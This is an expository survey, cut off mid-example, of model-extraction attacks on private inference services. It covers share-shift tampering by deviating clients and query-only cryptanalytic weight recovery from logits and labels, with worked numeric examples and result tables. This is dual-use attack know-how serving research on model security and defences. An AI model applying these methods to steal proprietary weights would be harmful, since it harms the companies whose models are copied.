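# Extracting a neural network from a private inference service: breaking the protocol compared with only sending queries

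## What private inference hides and what the answers reveal

Private inference is a cryptographic protocol that lets a client run a company's neural network on the client's own data and receive the model's answer. The company, which runs the server, learns nothing about the data, and the client does not see the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Medical diagnosis and financial analysis are the usual examples, because the client is often not allowed to hand over its records and the company does not want to hand over its model.

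*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gives several reasons for companies to guard a model's weights. The weights are a trade secret, since collecting data, tuning and training all cost money. Anyone who has them can also more easily build inputs that fool the model, and can sometimes reconstruct pieces of the training data.

Model extraction means trying to copy a model with only outside access to it. A client of a private inference service can attempt this in two ways. It can follow the protocol exactly, choose its inputs carefully and study the answers. This is called query-only or black-box extraction, and cryptographers call such a client honest, whatever its intentions. The client can instead send messages that the protocol does not allow, which makes it a deviating client.

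### How a hybrid protocol runs a network

These networks alternate linear and nonlinear layers. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias, computing y = w·x + b. A nonlinear layer then applies a fixed function to each result, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutions, the usual linear layers in image models, are a special case of this multiplication.

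No single cryptographic tool handles both linear and nonlinear layers well. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which suits linear layers. But its efficient versions permit only a fixed number of successive multiplications, and *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) puts the practical limit at three or four layers when a network runs under such encryption alone. A garbled circuit can compute any function, including a ReLU. One party, the garbler, encodes the function as a circuit in which every wire carries one of two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. The other party receives exactly one label per wire and can evaluate the circuit without knowing which bits its labels represent. It gets the labels for its own input by oblivious transfer, a sub-protocol that delivers the requested label without revealing to the sender which one it was.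 Garbled circuits require heavy communication for every ReLU.

Hybrid protocols therefore use homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and two-party computation, such as garbled circuits, for the ReLUs. Chen and Fan describe the cycle as follows.

1. The client encrypts its input x under its own key and sends the ciphertext to the server.
2. The server applies its weights and bias to the ciphertext. It now has an encryption of y, which it cannot read.
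3. The server picks a random number r, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result back. The client decrypts and finds y − r.
4. Client and server enter their two numbers, y − r and r, into the two-party computation for the ReLU. Each receives a new random-looking number, and the two add up to z = ReLU(y).
5. The client encrypts its part of z and sends it. The server adds its own part under encryption and goes on to the next linear layer with an encryption of z.

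After the last layer, either the server sends the client its part of the result, or the client and server run one more computation that outputs only the highest-scoring class.

The pairs of numbers in steps 3 and 4 are secret shares, which are two random-looking numbers, held by different parties, that add up to a hidden value. The addition is modular, so the numbers wrap round at a fixed size, as hours do on a clock. Because r is uniformly random, y − r is too, and either share by itself is compatible with every possible y. Cryptographers call this perfect hiding, and it works no matter how much computing power the holder has.

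Many systems do the heavy computation before the client has its input. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (2023) describes the best-known such protocol, Delphi. In the offline phase, the client picks a random r for each layer and sends it encrypted to the server. The server picks a random s and returns an encryption of w·r − s, where w is the layer's weights. The client decrypts this and keeps it as its share. In the online phase, the server holds x − r, where x is the layer's input, and computes its own share, w·(x − r) + s. The r and s terms cancel when the shares are added, leaving w·x, and the online phase needs no homomorphic encryption.

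### A share shift in numbers

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 97 and a weight inside the network is 3. The value arriving at it is 34, which neither party knows. The client holds r = 50, and the server holds 34 − 50, which is 81 modulo 97. The server's random s is 11. The client's share of the product is 3·50 − 11 = 139, which reduces to 42, and the server's is 3·81 + 11 = 254, which reduces to 60. The shares add up to 102, or 5 modulo 97, which matches the direct product 3·34 = 102.

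Now the client enters 72 into the ReLU computation instead of the 42 that the protocol requires. The shares add up to 60 + 72 = 132, which is 35 modulo 97. This is a share shift: the client added 30 to its share, so the hidden value moved from 5 to 35. The client has learned neither 5 nor 35, because its share of 42 is equally consistent with all 97 possible values of the server's share. It knows only that the computation continues from a value 30 higher than the true one.

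The server doesn't detect the change, because the garbled circuit accepts whatever labels the client asked for and oblivious transfer hides the client's choice. In Chen and Fan's version, where the client encrypts its ReLU output and sends it back, the encryption that protects the client's data also hides the tampering. A client can make such a change at the input and output of every nonlinear layer. If the numbers from 49 to 96 stand for −48 to −1, as is customary, the same shift of 30 raises a hidden −20 to 10, and the ReLU returns 10 instead of zero. This affects the final answer, which the client sees.

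### Security measured against an ideal service

Cryptographers define a protocol's security by comparing it with an imaginary ideal service. The server and client give their inputs to a trusted third party, which computes f(x), where f is the function the network computes and x is the client's input. The third party gives f(x) to the client and reveals nothing else. A real protocol is secure if no party gains more from it than from the ideal service. *SecMoE* (2026), a protocol for networks that send each input through a few selected sub-networks, uses this comparison, as do most papers in the field.

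"Gains nothing" has an exact definition based on a simulator, a program that produces a fake record of the protocol. *Pacifo* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the client's view consists of its input, its random choices and all messages it received. The protocol protects the weights if an efficient simulator, given only the client's input and the output, can produce a record that no efficient test distinguishes from the real view. A client that could extract a weight from the real messages could then also extract it from the fake ones, which the simulator made without the weights.

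Under semi-honest security (also called "honest-but-curious"), this is proven only for parties that follow the protocol and merely try to learn from what they see. Under client-malicious security, it must hold for a client that behaves in any way, while the server is still semi-honest. The simulator then has to work out what input the deviating client's actual messages amount to, pass that input to the ideal service and build the rest of the record from the reply. In *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), the server checks all of the client's shares for consistency before it releases the result, so a client that shifts a share gets no answer.

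There is a practical argument for the lopsided model. One company runs the server and has a reputation to lose. There are many clients, and Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out in their conference slides for *MUSE* (2021) that these clients have varied setups and incentives and can easily stay anonymous. Their work also contained the first extraction attack that used share shifts, and Chen and Fan later built one for services that return only class labels. According to *RobPI* (2026), a malicious client can also use such tampering to change a model's prediction, with three to eight times fewer queries than the best comparable attacks on an ordinary, unencrypted service.

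The ideal service accepts any input x. A client may send a photograph, random noise, or a thousand points that differ only in the sixth decimal place, and may choose each one after seeing the previous answer. The semi-honest and client-malicious models both use this ideal service as their standard, so query-only extraction breaks no security promise that any of these protocols makes. Carlini and colleagues note in their introduction that the standard guarantee of secure inference does not hide what the prediction itself reveals about the function, and that work on secure inference often assumes without argument that it reveals little. Their own attack recovers the weights of small networks from numerical outputs. It needs only an oracle that answers queries, and they list secure inference as one setting that provides such an oracle.

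They also give a reason to distrust the assumption. A block cipher is a function with a secret key, and its designers spend years making sure that an attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs cannot work out the key. A neural network is a function with secret weights, but its designers aim for accuracy, so it would be odd if it happened to resist the same kind of attack. In support of the assumption, Carlini and colleagues cite a proof that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as depth grows. However, the proof covers only learners that see statistical summaries of the data, and an extraction attacker sees individual answers to inputs it has chosen.

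Private inference also removes a defence against extraction. A company that receives unencrypted inputs can look for suspicious ones and cut off the customer who sent them. Under private inference, the company sees only ciphertexts and secret shares, so it can only count queries.

*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) assumes, as Xu and colleagues do, that both parties know the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Protocols of this sort can hardly hide it, because the client takes part in every layer and can tell a linear step from a garbled circuit. The query-only attack of Carlini and colleagues also requires the architecture, so the protocol gives the attacker useful information that a plain prediction service need not reveal.

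### What deviation can add

Under semi-honest security, a client that follows the protocol learns only what its inputs and the answers reveal. After q runs on inputs x₁ to x_q, it could have computed everything it has seen from the q pairs of input and answer. The advantage of breaking the protocol is any information the client learns that it could not have computed from such pairs.

In Chen and Fan's notation, an honest client obtains C(x₀), the model's answer on input x₀. If the protocol has only semi-honest security, a deviating client obtains C(x₀, {δy, δz}), where the extra arguments are the shifts it can apply before and after each nonlinear layer. An honest client can only get the answer for which all these shifts are zero.

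A client that breaks the protocol can gain two things over one that only sends queries. It can learn facts about the weights that no number of answers would reveal, or it can learn facts that the answers do reveal, but with fewer queries or less computing. The definition of the simulator already gives some reason to count the second as a gain, since it refers to efficient programs rather than programs with unlimited time. But comparing the queries and computing needed requires specifying what the client is trying to obtain and what kind of answer it receives.

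### What counts as a copy

Chen and Fan take over a classification by Jagielski and colleagues with four goals.

- Exact extraction recovers all the weights themselves.
- Functionally equivalent extraction yields a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input, though its weights may be reordered or rescaled.
- Fidelity extraction aims at agreement on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, for instance photographs of the sort the model was trained on. Fidelity is the share of such inputs on which copy and original agree.
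- Task accuracy extraction wants a model that does the job as well as the original or better, as judged by the correct answers.

Fidelity, the rate at which the copy agrees with the original, is easy to confuse with task accuracy. If the original and the copy are each right on 90% of inputs but make their mistakes on different ones, they disagree on 20% of inputs, and the copy's fidelity is only 80%. A faithful copy reproduces the original's errors, which is very useful to someone who wants to find, at leisure, the inputs the original gets wrong, but of little use to someone who only wants a cheap classifier.

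Because computers round numbers, functional equivalence needs a tolerance. Carlini and colleagues call two models f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs in S. Their copy of a network with about 100,000 weights has a worst-case error of roughly 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸.

A copy can closely match a network's answers even when its weights are quite different. For this reason, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, do not call their result parameter recovery, although their copies of two small artificial networks matched the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs. These figures also make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice, because several of its steps read gradients and internal values that a real client would not see.

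### What the service returns

The output interface is what the service returns for each query. Biswas and colleagues distinguish five: the predicted class label alone, the label with its probability, the top few probabilities, all the probabilities, and the logits. Logits are the last layer's raw scores, one per class, which a formula called softmax turns into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the full set of probabilities determines the logits up to one common constant. Chen and Fan treat these last two interfaces as equivalent.

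With K classes, a label carries at most log₂ K bits, about 3.3 bits for ten classes and 10 for a thousand. A vector of ten logits in 32-bit floating-point format occupies 320 bits. The bound limits what one response can reveal, but Biswas and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how many responses an attack needs.

In private inference, the definition of f includes what the service returns to the client. An ideal service that returns logits is therefore different from one that returns only labels, and a protocol can be secure with respect to either. The company chooses what to return, and returning less information requires one more two-party computation at the end. An honest client has the least information to work with when it receives only labels, which the literature calls the hard-label setting.

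### Why the answers do not fix the weights

Two changes to a ReLU network leave every output the same. The first is to swap two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, so that the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The second is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and 4 and bias −6 computes 6 + 4 − 6 = 4 on the inputs 3 and 1, and if its outgoing weight is 5, it contributes 20 to the next layer. If its weights and bias are halved to 1, 2 and −3 and its outgoing weight is doubled to 10, it computes 2 and still contributes 20. This works because scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number scales its output by the same number. A negative factor generally changes the function.

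If the service returns only labels, the answers leave more of the last layer undetermined. Multiplying all class scores by a positive number, or adding the same quantity to each, does not change which is largest. For example, tripling scores of 1, 4 and 2 and adding 5 gives 8, 17 and 11, and the second class still has the highest score. The added quantity can vary with the input, as long as it is the same for all classes.

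No number of queries removes these ambiguities, so query-only extraction can reach functional equivalence at most. Chen and Fan claim exact extraction for attacks that shift shares. A client making such an attack handles its shares neuron by neuron, in the server's own order and at the server's own scale, so it obtains information that cannot be learned from the answers. This is a gain by the definition above, but it has very little practical value because a reordered and rescaled network answers every query identically. A thief, or a company worried about one, would care more about how many queries each kind of client needs to reach a working copy.

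### Queries per parameter

Researchers commonly measure how many queries an attack needs in queries per parameter, the number of model calls divided by the number of weights recovered. Chen and Fan use this unit in their survey of earlier attacks. They put the logit attack of Carlini and colleagues at around 200, their own label-only attack with share shifts at around 50, and the earlier share-shifting attack, which gets logits, at one divided by the number of classes. Methods that train a copy on the model's answers range from far below one to about 100. They typically do not try to recover individual weights, though, so their figures are queries divided by the model's size and don't measure how much of the model was recovered.

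The number of queries needed per parameter also varies more than tenfold between networks, so 200 is not a constant of the method. The query counts that Carlini and colleagues report work out to about 24 per parameter for a network with one hidden layer and 25,120 weights, and more than 300 for one with two hidden layers and 420 weights. Queries per parameter also leaves out the attacker's own computation. Carlini and colleagues measure an attack by both its queries and its computation, as cryptanalysts do for attacks on ciphers.

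The main problem with counting queries here is that it treats them all alike. An ordinary prediction request sends an image and gets back a few numbers. *CryptoNite* (2021), which measures the overhead of hybrid protocols including their offline phase, reports a maximum storage requirement of 5.3 gigabytes, on the client's side, because of garbled circuits. An ordinary garbled circuit can be used only once, so each query needs a new set. At that rate, an attack that spends 200 queries on each of a million weights would move about an exabyte. Newer protocols have greatly reduced the traffic. The overhead also grows with the number of ReLUs, so it is small for the tiny networks in most extraction experiments.

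An encrypted query takes more work than a plain one, whether or not the client follows the protocol. Comparing attacks by the ratio of their query counts is therefore fair when both use the same protocol, but not when the query-only attack was measured on a plaintext service and the share-shifting attack on an encrypted one. Fifty encrypted queries may well take a client more work than two hundred plain ones. The server also does much of the work, garbling circuits and multiplying ciphertexts for every request, so a company that sells private inference has to charge for that work or limit how much of it one customer can demand.

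## Recovering weights from logits without breaking the rules

When a service returns logits, a client that follows the protocol can sometimes recover the network's weights to many decimal places. Most work on the problem builds on the method that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020, which relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Around most inputs, a small change leaves every ReLU on the same side of its switching point, so the network's slope stays constant. The slope changes only where some ReLU switches on or off.

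An input at which exactly one ReLU is at its switching point is a critical point of that neuron. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the critical points are the solutions of w·x + b = 0. They form a flat surface (a line if the network has two inputs) whose tilt determines the ratios between the weights. The attacker therefore looks for inputs where the slope of the output changes abruptly and measures the change.

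### One neuron by hand

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1). The attacker knows this shape but not the numbers 2, 3, −2 and 1.

The attacker searches for a critical point along a line, for example by holding x₂ at 2 and comparing x₁ = 0 with x₁ = 4. Near x₁ = 0 the output stays at 0. At x₁ = 4 it is 18 and rises by 6 per unit of x₁. The slopes differ, so the output bends somewhere in between. If it bends only once, the two straight pieces must meet where 18 + 6(x₁ − 4) = 0, which is x₁ = 1, and the output there must be 0. A query at (1, 2) returns 0, so the attacker accepts it as a critical point. If several neurons had switched along the way, the output would almost always differ from the prediction, and the attacker would split the interval and try again. Plain binary search takes about one query per bit of precision, and this shortcut avoids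 most of those queries.

The gradient lists the slopes in each input direction. For x₁ slightly above 1 it is (6, −4), the neuron's weights times its outgoing weight of 2. For x₁ slightly below 1 it is (0, 0), so the gradient jumps by (6, −4) at the critical point. Dividing this jump by its first entry cancels the outgoing weight and gives (1, −2/3), the neuron's signature, which is its weights up to a common factor. At the critical point, 1 − (2/3)·2 + b must be zero, so the bias b is 1/3.

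The signature does not determine the neuron's sign. A neuron computing ReLU(−x₁ + (2/3)x₂ − 1/3) has the same boundary line but is active on the other side of it. With an outgoing weight of 6, its gradient goes from (−6, 4) to (0, 0) as x₁ rises past 1, again a jump of (6, −4). The two versions differ only by a linear function, and in a larger network the other neurons could account for that difference.

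In the toy network, a small step to each side of (1, 2) shows whether the signature has the right sign. The output is 0 at (1, 2) and (0.9, 2) but 0.6 at (1.1, 2), so the neuron is active where x₁ is larger, and the sign is right. At (4, 2) the recovered neuron computes 4 − 4/3 + 1/3 = 3 while the service returns 18, so the outgoing weight is 6. The copy is 6·ReLU(x₁ − (2/3)x₂ + 1/3), which equals the original on every input.

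A client sees outputs and not gradients, so it has to estimate the jump from differences. Carlini and colleagues step a small distance ε both ways along a direction Δ and compute

(f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)) / ε.

This is zero wherever the network is locally linear. At a critical point of a first-layer neuron it equals c·|w·Δ|, where c is the same for every direction. With ε = 0.1, the toy network gives 6 along x₁ and 4 along x₂. The absolute value removes the signs of the individual weights, but the attacker can recover their relative sign by stepping along both axes at once. The result is 2, which is 6 − 4 rather than 6 + 4, so the two weights have opposite signs.

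### From one neuron to a whole network

In a network with many neurons, the attacker cannot tell from a bend which neuron caused it or which layer that neuron is in. Carlini and colleagues search along many random lines until they have at least two critical points for every neuron, which for N neurons takes rather more than N log N points. Each point yields a candidate signature. Two points of the same first-layer neuron yield the same signature, so the attacker keeps candidates that come up repeatedly and discards the rest as coming from deeper neurons.

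With the first layer known, the attacker can compute that layer's output for any input and treat the second layer as the new first one, but the attack becomes harder in two ways. First, the attacker cannot change the second layer's inputs one at a time, because they come out of the first layer's ReLUs. It instead moves the network's input in many random directions, computes how each move changes the second layer's inputs, and solves the resulting linear equations for the weights. Second, at any given point about half of the previous layer's neurons output zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on anything the attacker can measure at that point, and each critical point gives only a partial signature.

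Suppose two points give (2, 4, 0, 6, 0) and (3, 6, 0, 0, 12), where zeros stand for missing entries. The first two entries are in the same proportion in both vectors, which suggests that both belong to one neuron. Multiplying the second vector by 2/3 and merging it with the first gives (2, 4, 0, 6, 8), with the third weight still missing. In practice, the attack requires more entries to agree, to avoid merging two neurons by accident. To find the missing weight, the attacker follows the neuron's critical surface. The surface bends wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off, and the attacker can see different weights beyond the bend because a different set of earlier neurons is active. Carlini and colleagues choose directions that lead towards the missing weights, which takes several orders of magnitude fewer queries than moving at random.

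The sign test from the toy example also works if the layers get narrower from input to output. The attacker can usually find an input that raises one neuron's value slightly while keeping the rest of its layer fixed, and another that lowers it. One of the two leaves the output unchanged, because the ReLU blocks the change. In an expansive network, where some layer has more neurons than the number of values it takes in, such inputs generally do not exist, so Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs in the layer and check which one is consistent with the critical points of the next layer. This needs few extra queries but 2ⁿ trials for n neurons.

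Rounding errors also build up. The first weight measurements are accurate to about 10⁻⁶, but by the second layer the error grows to 10⁻⁴, which can make the third layer unrecoverable. So after each layer, the attacker uses its copy to predict inputs where a given neuron switches on or off, searches the real network for the true critical points nearby, and solves for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The output layer has no ReLU, so ordinary least squares recovers its weights, including their signs.

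### What the 2020 attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues report results for six networks. In the table, "784-128-1" means 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output. The earlier attacks are by Jagielski and colleagues for the networks with one hidden layer, and by Rolnick and Körding for two of the deeper networks.

| Network | Parameters | Queries, earlier attack | Largest weight error, earlier attack | Queries, 2020 attack | Largest weight error, 2020 attack | Worst output error, 2020 attack |
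|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 300,000 | 0.31 | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 0.29 | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 4.2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 34 million | failed | 140,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | – | – | 228,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
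| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | – | – | 371,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

According to the abstract, the attack is 2²⁰ (about a million) times more precise than earlier work. The improvement in the table is well above that, with weight errors shrinking by factors of about 17 million to 380 million on the three networks where a comparison is possible. The abstract also reports 100 times fewer queries, but this holds only for the deeper networks. With one hidden layer, the new attack used 2 to 2.5 times as many queries as the old one, though the old copies were very poor, with worst-case output errors above 20.

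Extracting the largest network took under an hour. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, later reran the extraction on the smaller networks. It took 17 seconds for the 1,110-parameter network, 40 seconds for the 4,020-parameter one and 67 seconds for the 420-parameter one. Their reruns used 1.3 to 3.2 times as many queries as the original table reports, so the published counts are better read as results from good runs than as fixed requirements.

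Carlini and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind secure inference, that a network's outputs do not reveal its weights, is false. They have shown this for small networks, and the sizes in the table suggest that the attack gets harder with depth. Only the networks with a single hidden layer have more than a few thousand parameters, and none has more than three hidden layers.

### Finding signs without trying every combination

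The exhaustive search for signs was the most obvious obstacle to extracting larger networks, since a layer of 256 neurons would need 2²⁵⁶ trials. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with three methods whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

For most layers, the attacker uses a method called the neuron wiggle to find which side of a critical point a neuron is active on. Starting at the critical point, the attacker makes a tiny change to the input, chosen to change the target neuron's value as much as possible, then makes the opposite change and compares the effects on the output. On the active side, the neuron's large change passes through to the later layers, while on the other side the ReLU blocks it and only the smaller changes in the other neurons get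 through.

A single wiggle is weak evidence. Chen, Dong and colleagues estimate in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that when the target neuron moves by some amount, each other neuron in a layer of width d moves by about that amount divided by √d. In a layer of 256, each of the other 255 neurons moves about a sixteenth as far as the target, but the square root of their summed squared changes nearly equals the target's change. So the change in the whole layer is only about √2 times larger on the active side, and later layers can easily reverse that difference in the output. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeat the wiggle at 200 critical points and take a majority vote.

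Their other two methods work on particular layers. The first applies near the input, where the attacker still has nearly full control of what reaches a layer, and finds all of the layer's signs by solving a single system of linear equations. The second is for the last hidden layer, where the wiggle is less reliable because a neuron with a small outgoing weight hardly affects the output however far it moves. The map from that layer to the output is the same for every input, so the attacker can collect equations from many unrelated inputs and solve for all the signs together.

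They tested this on a network that classifies small colour images from the CIFAR10 dataset, with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding the signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They recovered only the signs, not the whole network, and started from correct signatures on the assumption that the 2020 method would have supplied them.

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, tested that assumption by putting both halves of the attack into one program. For the second layer of a 60-30-30-1 network, they estimate the exhaustive sign search would take 5.4 million seconds, about two months. The neuron wiggle took 6.5 seconds, and their faster version took half a second. Recovering the signatures took 41 seconds, so it had become the slower half of the attack.

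Much of Foerster and colleagues' speed-up, which their abstract puts at up to 14.8 times, comes from using 15 critical points per neuron where Canales-Martínez and colleagues used 200. The extra points did not help. Neurons whose weights lie close to those of others in the same layer are hard to move separately, and when Foerster and colleagues shifted a neuron closer to its neighbours, the vote gave the wrong sign with high confidence. One wrong sign makes it impossible to recover the next layer's signatures. It also makes the copy less accurate. In one CIFAR10 model with eight hidden layers, flipping a single sign in the second layer lowered accuracy to about 95% of the original's, and flipping 28 lowered it to about 27%. To avoid such errors, they set the doubtful neurons aside, try every combination of their signs on the next layer in parallel, and drop the runs that produce errors. No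 layer in their tests had more than ten such neurons, so at most 1,024 runs were needed, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of doubtful neurons.

### Why the attack stopped at the third layer

Foerster and colleagues also attacked a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits, with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After more than 36 hours, they had recovered 6 of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. In a network with three such layers, the third took 19 hours and 44 million queries for 272 parameters, or more than 160,000 queries per parameter. The usual figure of about 200 is a poor guide to how many queries deep layers of trained networks need, partly because these networks have many neurons that rarely switch on, so random lines seldom cross their critical surfaces. The same attack ran several times faster on networks trained on random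 data.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating the Deep* that as networks get deeper, the attack slows down and, for two reasons, starts to give wrong answers.

One problem is a shortage of independent equations. Suppose that at some input only two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second. Small changes to the input can then vary the signal reaching the third layer in only two independent directions, too few to determine the three unknown weights from the active second-layer neurons. Any earlier layer can cause this, so the chance of avoiding it falls exponentially with depth. For example, if each earlier layer had a 60% chance of passing enough directions through, the equations would be solvable at 22% of critical points in the fourth layer and 3% in the eighth. In the 784-input MNIST network with eight layers of eight neurons, Liu and colleagues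 found that only about 6% of the fourth layer's critical points gave a correct signature.

They get round this by combining critical points. A point with too few equations still confines the weights to a family of solutions. A second critical point of the same neuron gives a different family, and the true weights lie in both. Intersecting the two often leaves one solution up to scale. To avoid combining points of different neurons, they accept a match only when there are more equations than unknowns, because families from different neurons would then almost never share a solution. With this change, at least 90% of the layer's critical points became usable.

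The other problem is in the grouping step. Carlini and colleagues had argued that deeper neurons are "exceedingly unlikely" to produce matching signatures by chance, so they assigned any signature that appeared often enough to the current layer. Liu and colleagues show that matches can arise without chance. If the same neurons in all the layers in between are active at two critical points of a deep neuron, those layers act as the same linear map at both points. The deep neuron then looks exactly like a neuron of the current layer, but its apparent weights are combinations of several layers' weights. To remove these false candidates, the attacker uses the fact that the surface of a current-layer neuron bends only at neurons the attacker already knows. The attacker predicts 100 points where the candidate's surface meets those known neurons and queries the real network there. If any of the points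 is off the surface, an unknown neuron must have bent it, and the attacker discards the candidate. Some deep neurons pass this test, so the attacker applies another filter after the intersections.

Liu and colleagues used these repairs and combined two of the sign methods of Canales-Martínez and colleagues to eliminate exhaustive search. They extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons from queries alone, recovering almost all the weights. The copy's relative error was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 73% of the input space. This is the deepest end-to-end extraction among these attacks, but it is less accurate than the results on shallow networks, which held to within about 10⁻⁷ on every input. In the CIFAR10 network, only 456 of about 25,000 weights are outside the first layer, which is the easiest to recover.

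### Other activations and unknown architectures

The method needs critical points, where the activation function bends. Carlini and colleagues regard the ReLU as their only fundamental assumption, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that any piecewise linear activation would work, while a smooth one such as the sigmoid has no critical points.

Chen and colleagues worked out the case of the PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a slope s instead of returning zero as the ReLU does. The network learns a separate s for each neuron. If the toy neuron above had s = 0.25, its gradient would be (6, −4) on one side and (1.5, −1) on the other. The jump would be (4.5, −3), whose ratio is still −2/3, so the same method recovers the signature. Signs are harder to recover. The test that looks for an unchanged output fails because a PReLU still passes on negative values, scaled by s. The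 neuron wiggle also gets weaker as s approaches 1, because the two sides become more alike.

They recover sign and slope together. One of their methods compares the linear functions that the network computes on either side of a critical surface. For the single toy neuron, this amounts to dividing 1.5 by 6. They assume that every slope lies between 0 and 1. Some such convention is necessary because a PReLU with slope s applied to z equals −s times a PReLU with slope 1/s applied to −z, so without a limit on the slopes each neuron would have two equally correct signs.

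Chen and colleagues tested their attack on several networks, including some trained on MNIST, and adapted it to services that return only the top few probabilities. The number of probabilities returned made no significant difference. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that the attacks on ReLU networks do not strictly need logits either, because the bends remain visible after softmax. Returning probabilities instead of logits is therefore a weak defence against an honest client, provided the probabilities are precise enough.

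All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers in the network and their widths. Shen and colleagues removed this assumption by guessing each layer's width, starting from one neuron and counting up. They found two signals that identify the correct width. First, when the guess is too high, the extra neurons are artefacts that contribute nothing to the real output, so their weights in the next layer's signatures come out as zero, and the number of zeros equals the number of extra neurons. Second, the sign test for narrowing networks needs control over every neuron in the layer, so it begins to work only when the guess is right.

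Their largest published example has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs, about 55,000 parameters. The version based on the sign test took 44 minutes and 8.4 million queries, and the one based on zeros took two and a half hours and 13.6 million. Both had worst-case output errors near 2 × 10⁻⁸. On three of the smaller networks, the experimenters gave the correct signs to the version based on zeros, so those runs are not full extractions. The result makes less difference for private inference than for an ordinary prediction service, since the client of a hybrid protocol usually already knows the architecture.

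### How the assumptions fit a private inference client

A private inference service cannot screen out the odd queries that these attacks send, but it can still stop the attacks by returning less precise answers. The attacks assume that the service computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and returns its full output. According to Foerster and colleagues, a correct wiggle typically changes the output by about 10⁻⁹, so rounding the answers to six decimals would usually hide the change. Carlini and colleagues say that adding noise or returning only the class label would easily break their attack, although different attacks that need only labels now exist.

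The shape of the network also matters. Every network recovered in these experiments is fully connected, so each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their method applies unchanged to convolutional networks, but their experiment does not include one. Most of the networks also narrow sharply after the input, for example from 784 values to 16 or 8, whereas Carlini and colleagues observe that almost all networks of practical interest are expansive. Shen and colleagues did recover one that widens, with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 60 neurons, in about six minutes. This took 5.9 million queries for about 5,700 parameters, or about 1,000 queries per parameter. Chen and colleagues report that even signature recovery fails in highly expansive networks, and they leave this as an open problem.

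## Recovering weights when only class labels are returned

A company worried about the attacks that use logits could return only the predicted class. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, points out that the papers presenting four earlier extraction attacks, including those of 2020 and 2023, all described this as a defence.

The logit attacks find a neuron's critical point by detecting the change in the output's slope there, but class labels don't reveal that slope. If the network labels inputs on both sides of the critical point "dog", the client doesn't learn that it crossed the point. The label changes only where two class scores tie, and at a typical tie no neuron is switching.

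Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first attack for this setting in 2024. It works on networks with a single output, where the label shows only whether that output is positive. The inputs at which the output is zero form the decision boundary, which consists of flat pieces. The same neurons are active throughout each piece, and its slope depends on their weights. For a network with n hidden neurons, n + 1 well-chosen patterns of active neurons determine all the weights. The client cannot tell which pattern a piece has, so it builds many candidate networks and discards those whose boundary slopes don't match the measured ones.

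The running time grows roughly as n·2^(n²+n+k), where k is the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for n = 4 neurons and 5 × 10³⁴ for n = 10. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as needing a polynomial number of queries, but the 2024 paper's own bound on queries also contains a factor of 2ⁿ. The 2024 experiments covered networks with up to about 100,000 parameters and took several hours on one processor core. By the 2025 paper's count, none of these networks had more than four hidden neurons, so nearly all their parameters were weights on the inputs.

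### Finding a neuron by following the boundary

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed the guessing by studying the places where the decision boundary bends. Take a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1,

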